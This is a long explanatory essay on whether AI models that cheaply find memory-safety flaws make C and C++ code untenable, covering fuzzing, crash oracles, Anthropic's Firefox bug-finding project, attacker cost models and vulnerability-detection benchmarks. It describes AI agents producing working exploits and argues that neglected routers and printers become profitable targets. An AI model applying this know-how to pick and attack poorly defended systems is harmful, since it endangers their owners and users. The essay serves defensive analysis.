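# Whether AI will make memory-unsafe software too dangerous to keep using

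## Memory-unsafe code and how its flaws are found and exploited

In a memory-safe programming language, a program can read and write only the memory that belongs to the data it is working on, and only while that data exists. C and C++ are not memory-safe, but programmers have used them to build the main operating systems, web browsers and media libraries, and attackers have exploited the resulting memory errors for decades. In early 2026, AI language models began finding hundreds of security flaws in well-tested code, many of them memory errors. Whether anyone can responsibly keep running memory-unsafe code depends partly on what these errors are, and on how much work it takes to turn a suspected error into an attack or into a fix installed on people's computers.

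### A list of three items

Suppose a program stores a list of three numbers side by side in memory, and a bug makes it try to read a fourth. It will read whatever is in the next memory cell, which might be data left over from earlier work or part of somebody's password.

A C program will usually read that cell anyway. It finds an item by starting at the list's address and moving forward the required number of places, and C doesn't check that number against the list's length. Programmers call the outcome "undefined behaviour" because the rules of C put no limit on what happens next. The program may crash, carry on with a wrong value, or seem to work for years.

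Rust is a newer language for the same kind of low-level work. A Rust program with the same mistake checks the position against the length before reading, and halts if the position is too large. The Rust Book's *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!* demonstrates this with a program that tries to read the hundredth item in a list of three. The program stops with a message that gives the length, the position and the line of code at fault. Halting is a nuisance and can be expensive on a busy server, but it prevents the mistake from exposing the password.

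The explainer *What is memory safety and why does it matter?*, which builds on an essay by Alex Gaynor, describes the same mistake in an application that stores many people's to-do lists. The cell after the end of one person's list may be the start of another person's, so a stray read can leak private data and a stray write can alter it. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, allowed stray reads. The Slammer worm of 2003 and the WannaCry ransomware relied on stray writes. Stray writes are usually worse because an attacker who controls what is written may be able to make the program run the attacker's own instructions.

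A program can access memory at the wrong time as well as in the wrong place. If it deletes a to-do list, reuses the memory for something else, and later looks up the first item of the deleted list, it gets whatever is now stored there. Programmers call this a use-after-free. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) classifies the two kinds of mistake under "spatial" and "temporal" memory safety. It also includes data races, in which two parts of a program running at the same time access the same memory without coordination, so that one can change a size the other has just checked.

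Programmers can check the length of data before copying it and still leave a flaw. In an example that Microsoft describes from its Edge browser, the check was correct, but a later line could change the size of a piece of text before the program copied it, making the check out of date. The repair was easy, since it only required moving the check closer to the copy, but the next reorganisation of the code could undo it.

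### Why C and C++ persist

Most languages in use today, including Java, Python and JavaScript, are memory-safe. They mostly rely on a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and reclaims memory it has finished with, and on a check each time the program accesses a list. Both slow the program, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) acknowledges in *Software Memory Safety* (2023). A payroll application can easily tolerate this, but the core of an operating system or a video decoder that must keep up with a live stream can tolerate less slowdown. Garbage collection can also cause unpredictable delays, according to *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies. Code that drives hardware also has to work with raw memory addresses, which most safe languages deliberately prevent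 programmers from using directly.

So for decades anyone who wanted C's speed took C's risks with it. Lord, in *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, credits Rust with ending that bargain: a Mozilla engineer began the language in 2006, and version 1.0 came out in 2015. The Rust compiler does much of its memory checking before the program ever runs, so the finished program needs no garbage collector. (Programmers can still mark portions as unsafe Rust, where the checks do not fully apply.)

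By 2015, however, an enormous amount of C and C++ was already in use. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that converting even a moderately sized C codebase to Rust has traditionally taken scarce experts several person-years. Many small libraries have only a handful of volunteers to maintain them. Even a new application written in a memory-safe language will almost certainly call C or C++ libraries, and CISA expects most developers to work with this mixture for the foreseeable future.

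### Where the 70% estimate comes from

People who argue for abandoning C and C++ often say that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities in code written in these languages are memory-safety flaws. That figure comes mainly from two companies' records of their own products.

Microsoft's security response team has classified every vulnerability reported to the company since 2004, according to Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019). Roughly 70% of those that the company fixed and gave a CVE (a numbered public record) were memory-safety flaws. That share barely changed in over a decade, a period CISA gives as 2006 to 2018. *Memory safety*, published by Chromium, the open-source project underneath Google's Chrome browser, covers 912 security bugs of high or critical severity since 2015, all in the version that ordinary users run. About 70% were memory-safety flaws, and half of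 those were use-after-frees.

Memory flaws also made up most of the bugs in two smaller counts. Lord cites an analysis by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 32 of 34 critical or high-severity bugs involved memory. He also cites Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that have no fix because the maintainer does not know of them. Of 58 zero-days that attackers used in 2021, 39 (67%) were memory-corruption flaws.

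These figures measure different things. Microsoft counted every flaw that received a CVE, Chromium counted only serious bugs, and Project Zero counted flaws that attackers had used. Their close agreement makes the estimate more believable than any one figure would. However, all three include only flaws that somebody has found. Memory-safety flaws are easier to detect automatically than most others, so their share of known flaws may well exceed their share of all flaws. This affects the Project Zero count less because attackers choose flaws that work, though they search with the same tools.

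A bigger problem is that people apply the 70% figure too broadly. IFP applies it to all vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, which nobody has measured. The evidence covers only a few very large, heavily attacked products over a particular stretch of years, and the share has since fallen in some of those. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* (2025) reports, from a later guide by the NSA and CISA, that Microsoft's figure fell from 70% in 2016 to 50%. Google once estimated that 90% of Android's vulnerabilities were memory-safety flaws. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% in 2025, after years in which Google steered new code towards memory-safe languages. The 70% figure is best read as a description of big products written mostly in C and C++, before their makers began to change languages.

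### Bugs, vulnerabilities, exploits and exploit chains

A bug is any mistake that makes a program misbehave, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to breach security. A harmless bug can become a vulnerability when the code around it changes, even if nobody edits the faulty line. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describe an example in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, acquired a harmless bug in 2003, and a reorganisation of the surrounding code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. An AI model found it 16 years later.

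An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as the contents of a file or control of the machine. Building one is much harder than finding the vulnerability. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn that into a working exploit. Modern systems also have mitigations, which are defences that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. For instance, a browser confines the code that handles web pages in a sandbox, so an attacker who breaks that code has not yet reached the rest of the computer.

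Getting past several such layers takes an exploit chain, in which each exploit makes the next one possible. The Trident attack on iPhones combined three memory-safety flaws, two use-after-frees and an out-of-bounds read. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) complain that much of the public debate calls all these things "bugs" and treats every count as equivalent. The complaint is fair, because an input that crashes a program may be of no use to an attacker, and an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a well-defended one.

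### Fuzzing, static analysis and crash oracles

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. To fuzz the video library FFmpeg, for example, researchers feed it millions of randomly generated video files and watch for crashes. Better fuzzers track which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new parts, and alter those further. Fuzzing has found many memory-safety flaws, but it tends to miss those that only a very unusual input triggers.

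Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool searches the source for suspicious patterns, such as code that copies data without first checking its length. It can cover code that no test reaches, but it often cannot tell whether the suspicious situation could really arise, so it produces many false alarms that developers must spend time dismissing. Mozilla had the same problem when it used earlier language models, such as GPT-4, to read Firefox's riskier code without running it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes those experiments as promising but impractical to scale, because too many of the reports were wrong.

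A crash oracle is a tool that automatically reports when a program has misused memory. The best known is AddressSanitizer. When a developer compiles a program with it switched on, it places forbidden zones around the program's data and tracks memory that the program has given up. In the toy case, an ordinary C program might read the fourth item and keep running without any error. Under AddressSanitizer, the program stops immediately and reports what it touched and where.

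Memory-safety flaws are unusually easy to confirm because the rule against reading past the end of a list holds in every program. A tool such as AddressSanitizer can therefore enforce it without any information about what a particular program should do. A logic flaw is a mistake in what a program allows, such as a website letting one customer open another's invoices. Every memory access involved may be valid, so recognizing the flaw requires knowing who was supposed to see which invoice. That knowledge is different for each application and often isn't written down. Pesoli and colleagues make the same contrast and conclude that tools can support the search for logic flaws far less directly.

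The difference matters a lot for language models because they produce plausible but false reports. With a crash oracle in the harness (the software around the model that runs its tests and checks its results), the model can propose a flaw, write an input that should trigger it, and run the program to see whether it crashes. Carlini and colleagues report no false positives in FFmpeg, and say that all 112 bugs Anthropic sent to Mozilla in an earlier project were real.

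Only 22 of the 112 real bugs counted as vulnerabilities. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) likewise reported that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs, 22 of them security flaws. A crash oracle can determine whether a program misused memory, but not whether an attacker could exploit the error. A run without a crash doesn't prove that the code is sound either, since it tests only the inputs somebody tried.

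### One flaw from suspicion to installed fix

The first flaw in that Firefox project shows the stages. Anthropic had set its model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free. At that point it was only a candidate report, meaning a suspected vulnerability.

One of the company's researchers then reproduced the problem on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and two more confirmed it. The team filed it in Mozilla's bug tracker with a description and a proposed patch that the model had written and the researchers had checked. By the time they had finished, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla soon encouraged them to send everything in bulk, without validating each item first.

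The exploit stage came as a separate experiment. Anthropic gave the model the vulnerabilities from the project and asked it to attack a test system through them, with a file read and a file written as proof. Several hundred attempts, at a cost of about 4,000 dollars, yielded two crude exploits, and those worked only because the researchers had removed protections such as the sandbox. (A stronger model did far better at the same task soon afterwards.)

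Meanwhile, Mozilla's engineers had to write and review fixes. A good fix has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, and checking that nothing else broke can take longer than checking that the flaw is gone. Most of the fixes went out in Firefox 148, but the flaws remained on every computer whose owner had not yet updated. Mozilla keeps the details of fixed security bugs private until most users have the new version, because publishing them earlier would help attackers target people who haven't updated.

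Each of these steps costs something, and different people pay. Pesoli and colleagues write the total cost of a search campaign, from the defender's side, as

$$C_{total} = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T$$

where the terms stand for:

- $C_G$, generating candidate reports
- $C_V$, validating them and removing duplicates
- $C_I$, establishing what an attacker could do with them
- $C_R$, preparing patches and tests
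- $C_T$, the work of prioritising, reviewing and shipping the fix

The sum stops when the fix ships. Installing it is a further cost, which falls on users and on the companies that run the software. For a validated finding alone, the price is

$$C_{finding} = \frac{C_G + C_V}{N_c \cdot \pi_s}$$

with $N_c$ the number of candidate reports and $\pi_s$ the fraction that turn out to be genuine vulnerabilities. In the Firefox project that fraction was 22 out of 112, or just under 20%, so Mozilla had to deal with about five reports for each vulnerability.

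Generating candidates cheaply does not necessarily make findings cheap, because each candidate has to be examined and the validation cost $C_V$ in the formula grows with their number. If a model produces ten times as many reports and most of them are worthless, $C_V$ rises tenfold while the number of genuine vulnerabilities hardly changes. Open-source maintainers have already had this problem. Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, quotes Mozilla's complaint that prompting a model to find a "problem" is cheap, while responding to the report is slow and expensive. A crash oracle lowers $C_V$, and so does a good report. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* singles out the minimal test cases that came with the findings, which let its engineers reproduce each issue quickly.

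### Dual use

The search works equally well for attackers and defenders. An input that crashes Firefox on a defender's machine also crashes it on an attacker's, and the search would have taken either of them the same twenty minutes. Security researchers call a capability like this dual-use. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made their model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them, and that they hadn't trained it specifically for either. Demonstration attacks also help defenders, because a busy maintainer can use them to decide which of fifty crashes to deal with first.

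When fuzzers were first used at large scale, people also worried that attackers would use them to find vulnerabilities faster, and according to Carlini and colleagues, attackers did. Defenders then adopted fuzzers too, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz now routinely run them on important open-source software.

An attacker with a validated finding has to turn it into an exploit, usually an exploit chain, and can stop after one success against one worthwhile target. A defender can often skip the exploit, but needs a correct fix, a maintainer with time to review it, a release, and then millions of people to install it.

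## The case that cheap discovery makes memory-unsafe code untenable

After decades of attacks, a great deal of C and C++ software is still in service. Some security researchers now think it survived largely because few people with the skill to attack it ever bothered, and that language models are taking this protection away. In its strongest form, their argument has five steps:

1. Old C and C++ code contains many vulnerabilities that nobody has found.
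2. A shortage of experts, more than good engineering, has kept attackers away from most of them.
3. Language models can do much of the experts' work, and anyone can run as many copies as they can pay for.
4. Maintainers can't fix these flaws one at a time, and get the fixes installed, as fast as attackers can find them.
5. So the owners of this code have to replace it, or isolate it from anything an attacker can send.

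The five steps come from several essays published in 2025 and 2026, whose authors don't all draw the same conclusion. No author defends all five steps in this form.

### What "untenable" means

An owner who is willing to absorb enough losses can keep almost any software running, so the conclusion needs a definition. Code is untenable if, over the years it would otherwise stay in use,

$$L_{keep} + R > M + L_{new}$$

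Here $L_{keep}$ is the expected loss from attacks if the code stays, $R$ is the cost of repairing it, $M$ is the cost of replacing it, and $L_{new}$ is the expected loss remaining after replacement. For isolation, $M$ is the cost of building and running the barrier. $L_{new}$ is never zero, because logic flaws can survive a rewrite and the rewrite will introduce some new bugs.

IFP provides figures to try this on. It assumes that an exploited vulnerability costs 4.8 million dollars on average, that a fix costs 3,000 dollars, and that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities. The average vulnerability then costs

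$$0.005 \times 4{,}800{,}000 + 3{,}000 = 27{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

and all but 3,000 of that is expected loss from attack. IFP estimates that rewriting 100 million lines of code for 100 million dollars would save about 2 billion. At 27,000 dollars each, those lines would have to contain about 74,000 memory-safety flaws, or one in every 1,350 lines. Nobody knows whether they do. The listed assumptions also make no allowance for flaws that the rewrite itself might introduce.

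The result depends mostly on the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, 0.5%. If they exploited 5% instead, each vulnerability would cost about $243,000, and the rewrite would save nearly as much even if the code had only a tenth as many flaws. So the argument about AI is largely about whether that percentage will rise.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that a company that leaks its customers' data is rarely liable for their losses. Memory-unsafe code can therefore be untenable for society even when the company running it saves money by leaving it alone.

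### Undiscovered flaws and scarce experts

Better tools keep finding more vulnerabilities, which supports the first step of the argument. Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, writes that people tend to assume the future rate of discovery will match the past rate, and recalls how badly that assumption failed when fuzzers improved. Gaynor works for Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject, but outsiders report the same thing. In the reader comments on *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) at LWN, a news site for Linux developers, a member of the Linux kernel's security list wrote that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct.

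The Linux kernel is among the most closely studied C programs, but many others have had almost no study. Thomas Ptacek explains why in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), the essay those readers were discussing. Ptacek spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, and remembers elite exploit developers learning in detail how font libraries arrange their data in memory. They had no interest in fonts, but font code handles data that an attacker controls, and understanding it helped them turn a memory error in a browser into a reliable exploit. Experts put up with that kind of study because browsers are valuable, high-status targets, but hardly anyone would do it for a printer.

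Ptacek notes that printers, routers and databases run in every regional bank and hospital chain in North America. A criminal who breaks into one can collect a ransom, but a reliable attack on Chrome is worth far more, so the most skilled attackers work on Chrome. IT departments have come to rely on those attackers going elsewhere, so they accept the risk of leaving weak devices in place. Fixing such a device may require someone to drive to the building and press a button on it.

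Murphy and Stone make the same case about companies. They describe "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, install updates slowly and employ few security staff. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been rational, because there were too few skilled attackers to target most of these companies.

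They infer that skilled labour must be the limit because they see many poorly defended companies and comparatively few attacks. They also mention another limit, the fear of arrest, which easier discovery would not remove. But the shortage of experts, unlike the fear of arrest, also explains why honest researchers neglected the same software. Large companies pay rewards for reported flaws, while a small project may not have an address to send a report to.

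### The attacker's break-even condition

An attacker who wants money will go after a target only if

$$V \cdot p > C_{find} + C_{exploit} + C_{deploy}$$

where $V$ is the value of the target to the attacker and $p$ is the chance of success. The costs are those of finding a vulnerability, building the exploit, and deploying it against the victims.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a similar model, in which an attacker's takings are the profit per victim times the number of victims. They point out that the costs depend surprisingly little on how many people use the program, because somebody has to understand the code before they can find a flaw in it, whether it has a thousand users or a million. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for an application with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper.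 So attacks on small programs tended to lose money, even though the programs were easier to break.

The figures in the following table are invented, based on the assumption that models cut the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw by 95% but don't change the cost of deployment.

| Invented target | Expected takings ($V \cdot p$) | Finding and exploiting, before | Deploying | Profit before | Profit after |
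|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular browser | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,850,000 |
| Office router | $150,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | −$70,000 | $120,000 |
| Booking program used by 40 clinics | $20,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | −$105,000 | −$10,000 |

The browser was worth attacking even before the cost fell, and the router becomes worth attacking afterwards. An attack on the booking program still loses a little money, because deployment alone costs more than the attack would bring in. If models could also handle deployment, for 5,000 dollars, an attack on the clinics would make a profit of 10,000 dollars.

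The scarcity of attackers' time protected small targets better than the condition implies. Even if an attack on the router had always made a profit of $50,000, a team that could make $900,000 from the browser in the same months would have ignored the router. This effect matters most in Ptacek's essay, and it disappears once an attacker can start another copy of a model instead of choosing between targets. Ptacek expects successful attackers to aim at everything.

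In 2025, using a model to search the smallest programs for flaws was not yet profitable for attackers. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had a model read the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54 of them, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of high severity. The run cost 270 dollars, which they judged to be more than an attacker could recover from programs with so few users. The extensions were written in JavaScript, so this wasn't a test of memory-safety flaws, but it does support the claim that nobody had been looking for flaws in such small programs. Only one of the developers they contacted replied, which suggests that few were ready to fix the flaws.

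### Models in place of experts

Ptacek thinks few tasks suit a language model better than exploit development. Models are trained on vast amounts of source code and on published descriptions of every common kind of flaw. A model can also test whether an exploit works and keep trying all night.

Heelan reached a similar view two months earlier through an experiment described in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Heelan gave agents built on two models a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked them for exploits under six combinations of mitigations and goals. The agents produced more than 40 exploits, and one of the models succeeded in all six settings. Heelan concluded that a group's ability to attack will soon depend on how many tokens (the units of text in which companies charge for their models) it can buy,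 and much less on how many hackers it employs.

For that to happen, according to Heelan, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help and check quickly and accurately whether it has found one. Exploit development meets both requirements, because the attacker can do all of it on a private machine. Moving around inside a victim's network is harder, since one wrong step may alert the defenders and end the attempt. In the break-even condition, $C_{find}$ and $C_{exploit}$ should therefore fall before $C_{deploy}$ does, which would make the routers worth attacking sooner than the clinics.

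QuickJS is far smaller and simpler than a major browser's JavaScript engine, as Heelan acknowledges, so the experiment provides little evidence about how browsers would fare. It provides better evidence about small devices. Heelan was "almost certain" that the same models could produce working exploits for many routers and internet-connected cameras in under a week, but the experiment did not include any of these devices.

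Ptacek put the argument to other veteran researchers, and none disputed its general direction. One expected sandboxes and other layered mitigations to keep exploits difficult even after flaws become easy to find, and another doubted that models could reproduce techniques that nobody has written down. Both may be right about Chrome. But a cheap printer is unlikely to have many layers of defence, and breaking into it shouldn't require undocumented techniques.

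### From slow repair to replacement

One LWN reader objected that if a model can find the flaws, the developers can run it too. Another replied that some developers won't want to use these tools and many small projects won't have time, so users of small programs in memory-unsafe languages will suffer. The kernel developers had enough people to cope. They brought in more maintainers, and most fixes took days.

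In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier expects AI to favour the defenders of new software, who can remove the easily found flaws before release. But much of the old software in connected devices and industrial equipment has no security team, and some of it cannot be patched. Schneier is also less confident that models will repair flaws as easily as they find them, because a repair needs testing against the whole system around it.

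Schneier adds that an attacker can spread the cost of finding one flaw over every product that contains it, while fixing it may require all the vendors of those products to cooperate. This makes $V$ in the break-even condition larger than it looks, since a flaw in one neglected library may give an attacker access to a hundred different devices.

IFP has a similar worry about shared libraries that volunteers maintain. Thousands of companies may depend on one of them, yet no single company has much reason to pay for its security. IFP's example is Log4j, one such library, in which a flaw exposed systems worldwide in 2021. It is a good example of scarce attention but a poor one for changing languages, because Log4j is written in Java, which is memory-safe. (IFP notes that the flaw had nothing to do with memory.)

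Ptacek reports that an Anthropic researcher also used a simple search to find a serious database flaw in Ghost, a popular publishing system, so cheap discovery threatens neglected software in any language. The case against C and C++ in particular has to rest on the argument's last step, that changing languages can remove a whole class of flaws at once.

Gaynor argues for that step from experience. A team once had an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database query was open to attack. The developers wrote a single safe function for making queries, moved every query over to it, and added an automatic check that rejected any other method, instead of reviewing the queries one by one. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two, and they stayed fixed. Gaynor regards memory-safe languages as the same kind of remedy for memory errors. Gaynor thinks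 teams that only fix individual flaws will keep falling behind until their maintainers burn out and it becomes a matter of luck which flaws get fixed.

The comparison makes rewriting C code look easier than it is. The developers in Gaynor's story could move many of the queries with a simple search-and-replace, and C has no single function through which every memory access could pass. The story does show that removing a class of flaws is better than fixing them individually when the removal takes little effort, but not whether replacing C is easy enough for this to apply.

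Schneier considers what to do if it isn't, or if nobody can patch the old software. Defenders could put an AI system in front of the software to scan incoming data and block attacks before they reach it. That is a form of isolation, and it would leave the C code in use. Schneier does not discuss memory-safe languages in the essay.

### Earlier versions of the argument

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which seven automated systems attacked one another and patched themselves. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and came last. In *AIs as Computer Hackers* (2022), Schneier recalls guessing at the time that machines would routinely beat people in about a decade. By 2022 Schneier no longer knew whether that guess was on track, and expected defenders to gain more than attackers, at least in the short term.

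In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, published the same year, Lohn and Jackson (2022) expected small targets to lose their protection against fraudulent email. They thought automated writing would change little for organisations that attackers already targeted often, but would put obscure organisations at greater risk, because it would become worthwhile for attackers to write them convincing messages.

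In *GPT-4 May Accelerate Finding and Exploiting Novel Security Vulnerabilities*, Kran, Balesni and colleagues (2023) report on two days of testing GPT-4. Their method found none of the known vulnerabilities they tried, of which there were at most ten. But they estimated that the model made it about ten times faster to understand a program without its source code. They forecast that models could discover new vulnerabilities on their own within one to three years, and suggested research into hardening software on a large scale.

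The forecast held up well. In 2024 Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program, before the faulty version was released. Even so, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that models were not yet good at finding zero-days in popular software, an assessment that was out of date within a year.

### The premises in dispute

Few people in this debate deny that old code has many flaws or that experts are scarce. Mozilla accepts both points but comes to the opposite conclusion. In a statement that LWN (2026) quotes, it says the search for flaws was "bottlenecked on scarce human expertise" and reports no kind of flaw that people can find but Claude Mythos Preview can't. Mozilla argues that attackers benefited from the gap between what machines could find and what months of human effort could find, and that if machines close this gap, defenders can find every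 flaw first.

This assumes that the flaws run out. Lohn and Jackson had already put the question in mathematical form. They describe the rate of discovery after searching for a time $t$ as $a t^{-b}$, where $a$ is the initial rate and $b$ sets how quickly it falls. The total found between time 1 and time $T$ is then

$$N(T) = a \, \frac{T^{1-b} - 1}{1 - b}$$

For basic fuzzing, Lohn and Jackson take $b = 3$, and the total number of flaws found can never exceed $a/2$. A faster fuzzer only gets the defender to that limit sooner. For many people searching separately, $b$ is about 0.4 and the total keeps growing, so over a long search, ten times the effort finds about four times as many flaws. Defenders can clean up the code if models behave like fast fuzzers, but if models behave like many people searching separately without tiring, attackers will keep finding new flaws in software already in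 use. Lohn and Jackson warned that such tools might do more harm than good.

A second disagreement is whether the owners of neglected code will find and fix its flaws. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding flaws. The extra investment helps the attacker when both sides are spending little, and the defender when both are spending a lot. Murphy and Stone object that many companies will not spend more until after a costly attack. ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt web security service, guesses that projects with the means and motivation to search their code with models might remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. It expects the other projects, except for a few unusually well-built ones, to become trivial to attack.

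The third step is also open to challenge from people who doubt that models can go beyond their training data and from people who see them as another bug-finding tool, like fuzzers. Even if models find flaws as well as Ptacek expects, $C_{deploy}$ has to fall before the smallest targets are worth attacking.

The last premise is that replacing the code costs less than it saves. Someone could accept every other premise and still keep the C code if rewriting it is expensive enough, or if most of the losses would continue with the new version.

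## The objection that models lack training data

Language models learn from existing text, so one can reasonably doubt that they have seen enough to replace experts in searching C and C++ code for vulnerabilities. Researchers have few confirmed examples of vulnerable code, and many of those are mislabeled. The most skilled attackers have never published some of their techniques. Companies also keep much of their source code private, so models have seen little of it.

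The shortage of labelled examples has turned out to matter little for finding memory-safety flaws, despite years of discouraging experiments. Private source code looks like a much weaker obstacle now that researchers have tested models on Windows in 2026. The objection that some techniques are unpublished still holds, but mainly for a few very well-defended targets.

### Badly labelled examples

A detector is a program that reads code and classifies it as vulnerable or safe. To train one, researchers need thousands of correctly labeled functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). Labeling them by hand takes too long, so most datasets come from past repairs. A script finds changes that fixed known vulnerabilities, labels the old version of every function in those changes as vulnerable, and labels everything else as safe.

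Programmers often tidy up nearby code while they fix a flaw, so a script that labels every changed function as vulnerable mislabels some harmless ones. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021) points out that researchers can get labels only for flaws that somebody reported and fixed, and that they treat the remaining code as harmless. This labels undiscovered flaws as safe, which is a problem when the debate is about how many of them exist.

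Croft, Babar and Kholoosi found that between 20% and 71% of the vulnerability labels in real-world datasets were wrong (*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, 2023). Hand-labelling doesn't always help, because even experts can disagree about which functions are vulnerable. Four security researchers spent 600 hours sorting the fixes behind Devign, a widely used dataset. Ding, Fu and colleagues then reviewed 50 of the functions labelled vulnerable and agreed with only 24% of the labels (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024). Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions from the same dataset and agreed with 68 of the labels (*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, 2023). Ding and colleagues used a stricter rule, which excluded flaws that involve several functions at once.

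### Detectors that could not recognise a repair

Bad labels and duplicates had made detectors look much better than they were. Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They labelled a function vulnerable only if a fix had changed that function alone or the public record of the vulnerability pointed to it. They also removed duplicates; in one older dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data. Finally, they tested detectors on newer code than they had trained them on.

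One of their measures was the F1 score. It combines precision $P$, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, with recall $R$, the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 68.26% on the older BigVul dataset and 3.09% on PrimeVul. Its training on BigVul explains part of the drop, but training it on PrimeVul instead raised its PrimeVul score to only 18.05%.

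Risse and Böhme had already found a more specific weakness, which is that detectors struggle to tell vulnerable code from repaired code. They took 13,100 C functions labelled vulnerable and added the repaired version of each. Six leading detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy on ordinary test data but only 43.4% on these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the order of a function's parameters, which neither adds nor removes a flaw, lowered accuracy on the ordinary data by between 2.3 and 10.6 points. The detectors apparently did badly on the pairs because they had learned what risky code tends to look like, and repaired code looks nearly the same.

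GPT-4 seemed to do no better. Ding and colleagues gave it pairs of vulnerable and repaired code from PrimeVul, and it labeled both versions correctly in only 12.94% of pairs, compared with 22.70% for random guessing.

### The same test in 2026

De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, tried the vulnerable-versus-repaired test on a small model that gives each function a score instead of a yes or no. They report the result as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose someone picks one vulnerable function and one repaired function at random. The AUC is the chance that the vulnerable one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

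$$\text{AUC} = P(s_v > s_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_v = s_r)$$

where $s_v$ is the vulnerable function's score and $s_r$ the repaired one's. If two vulnerable functions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two repaired ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the vulnerable function wins three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.

On 71 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a vulnerable function and its fixed version, the small model's AUC was 0.56 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.61). Its AUC was 0.73 when the vulnerable functions were compared with unrelated harmless ones instead. In one pair, the fix changed only one term in a loop, and the model scored the function 0.307 before the fix and 0.294 after it.

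Much larger models have trouble too. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 models in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% of PrimeVul pairs right and GPT-5.2 got 8%. Both scores look worse than GPT-4's two years earlier.

But the share of correct pairs is misleading by itself, because it depends heavily on how often a model answers "vulnerable". Imagine a model that ignores the code and flags each function with probability $p$. Then

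$$P(\text{correct pair}) = P(\text{reversed pair}) = p(1-p)$$

where a reversed pair is one in which the model flags the repaired version and clears the vulnerable one. A coin flip gets 25% of pairs right and another 25% exactly backwards. A model that flags nearly everything gets few of either. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. In the table below, the GPT-4 figures are from PrimeVul in 2024, and the three newer models faced a mixed set of 1,000 pairs, 423 of them from PrimeVul.

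| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Correct minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |

Opus 4.8 usually gave both versions the same answer. When its answers differed, it was right about nine times in ten, compared with about six in ten for GPT-4. That looks like progress, although the two models were tested on different pairs and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between correct and reversed pairs was too small to distinguish from zero.

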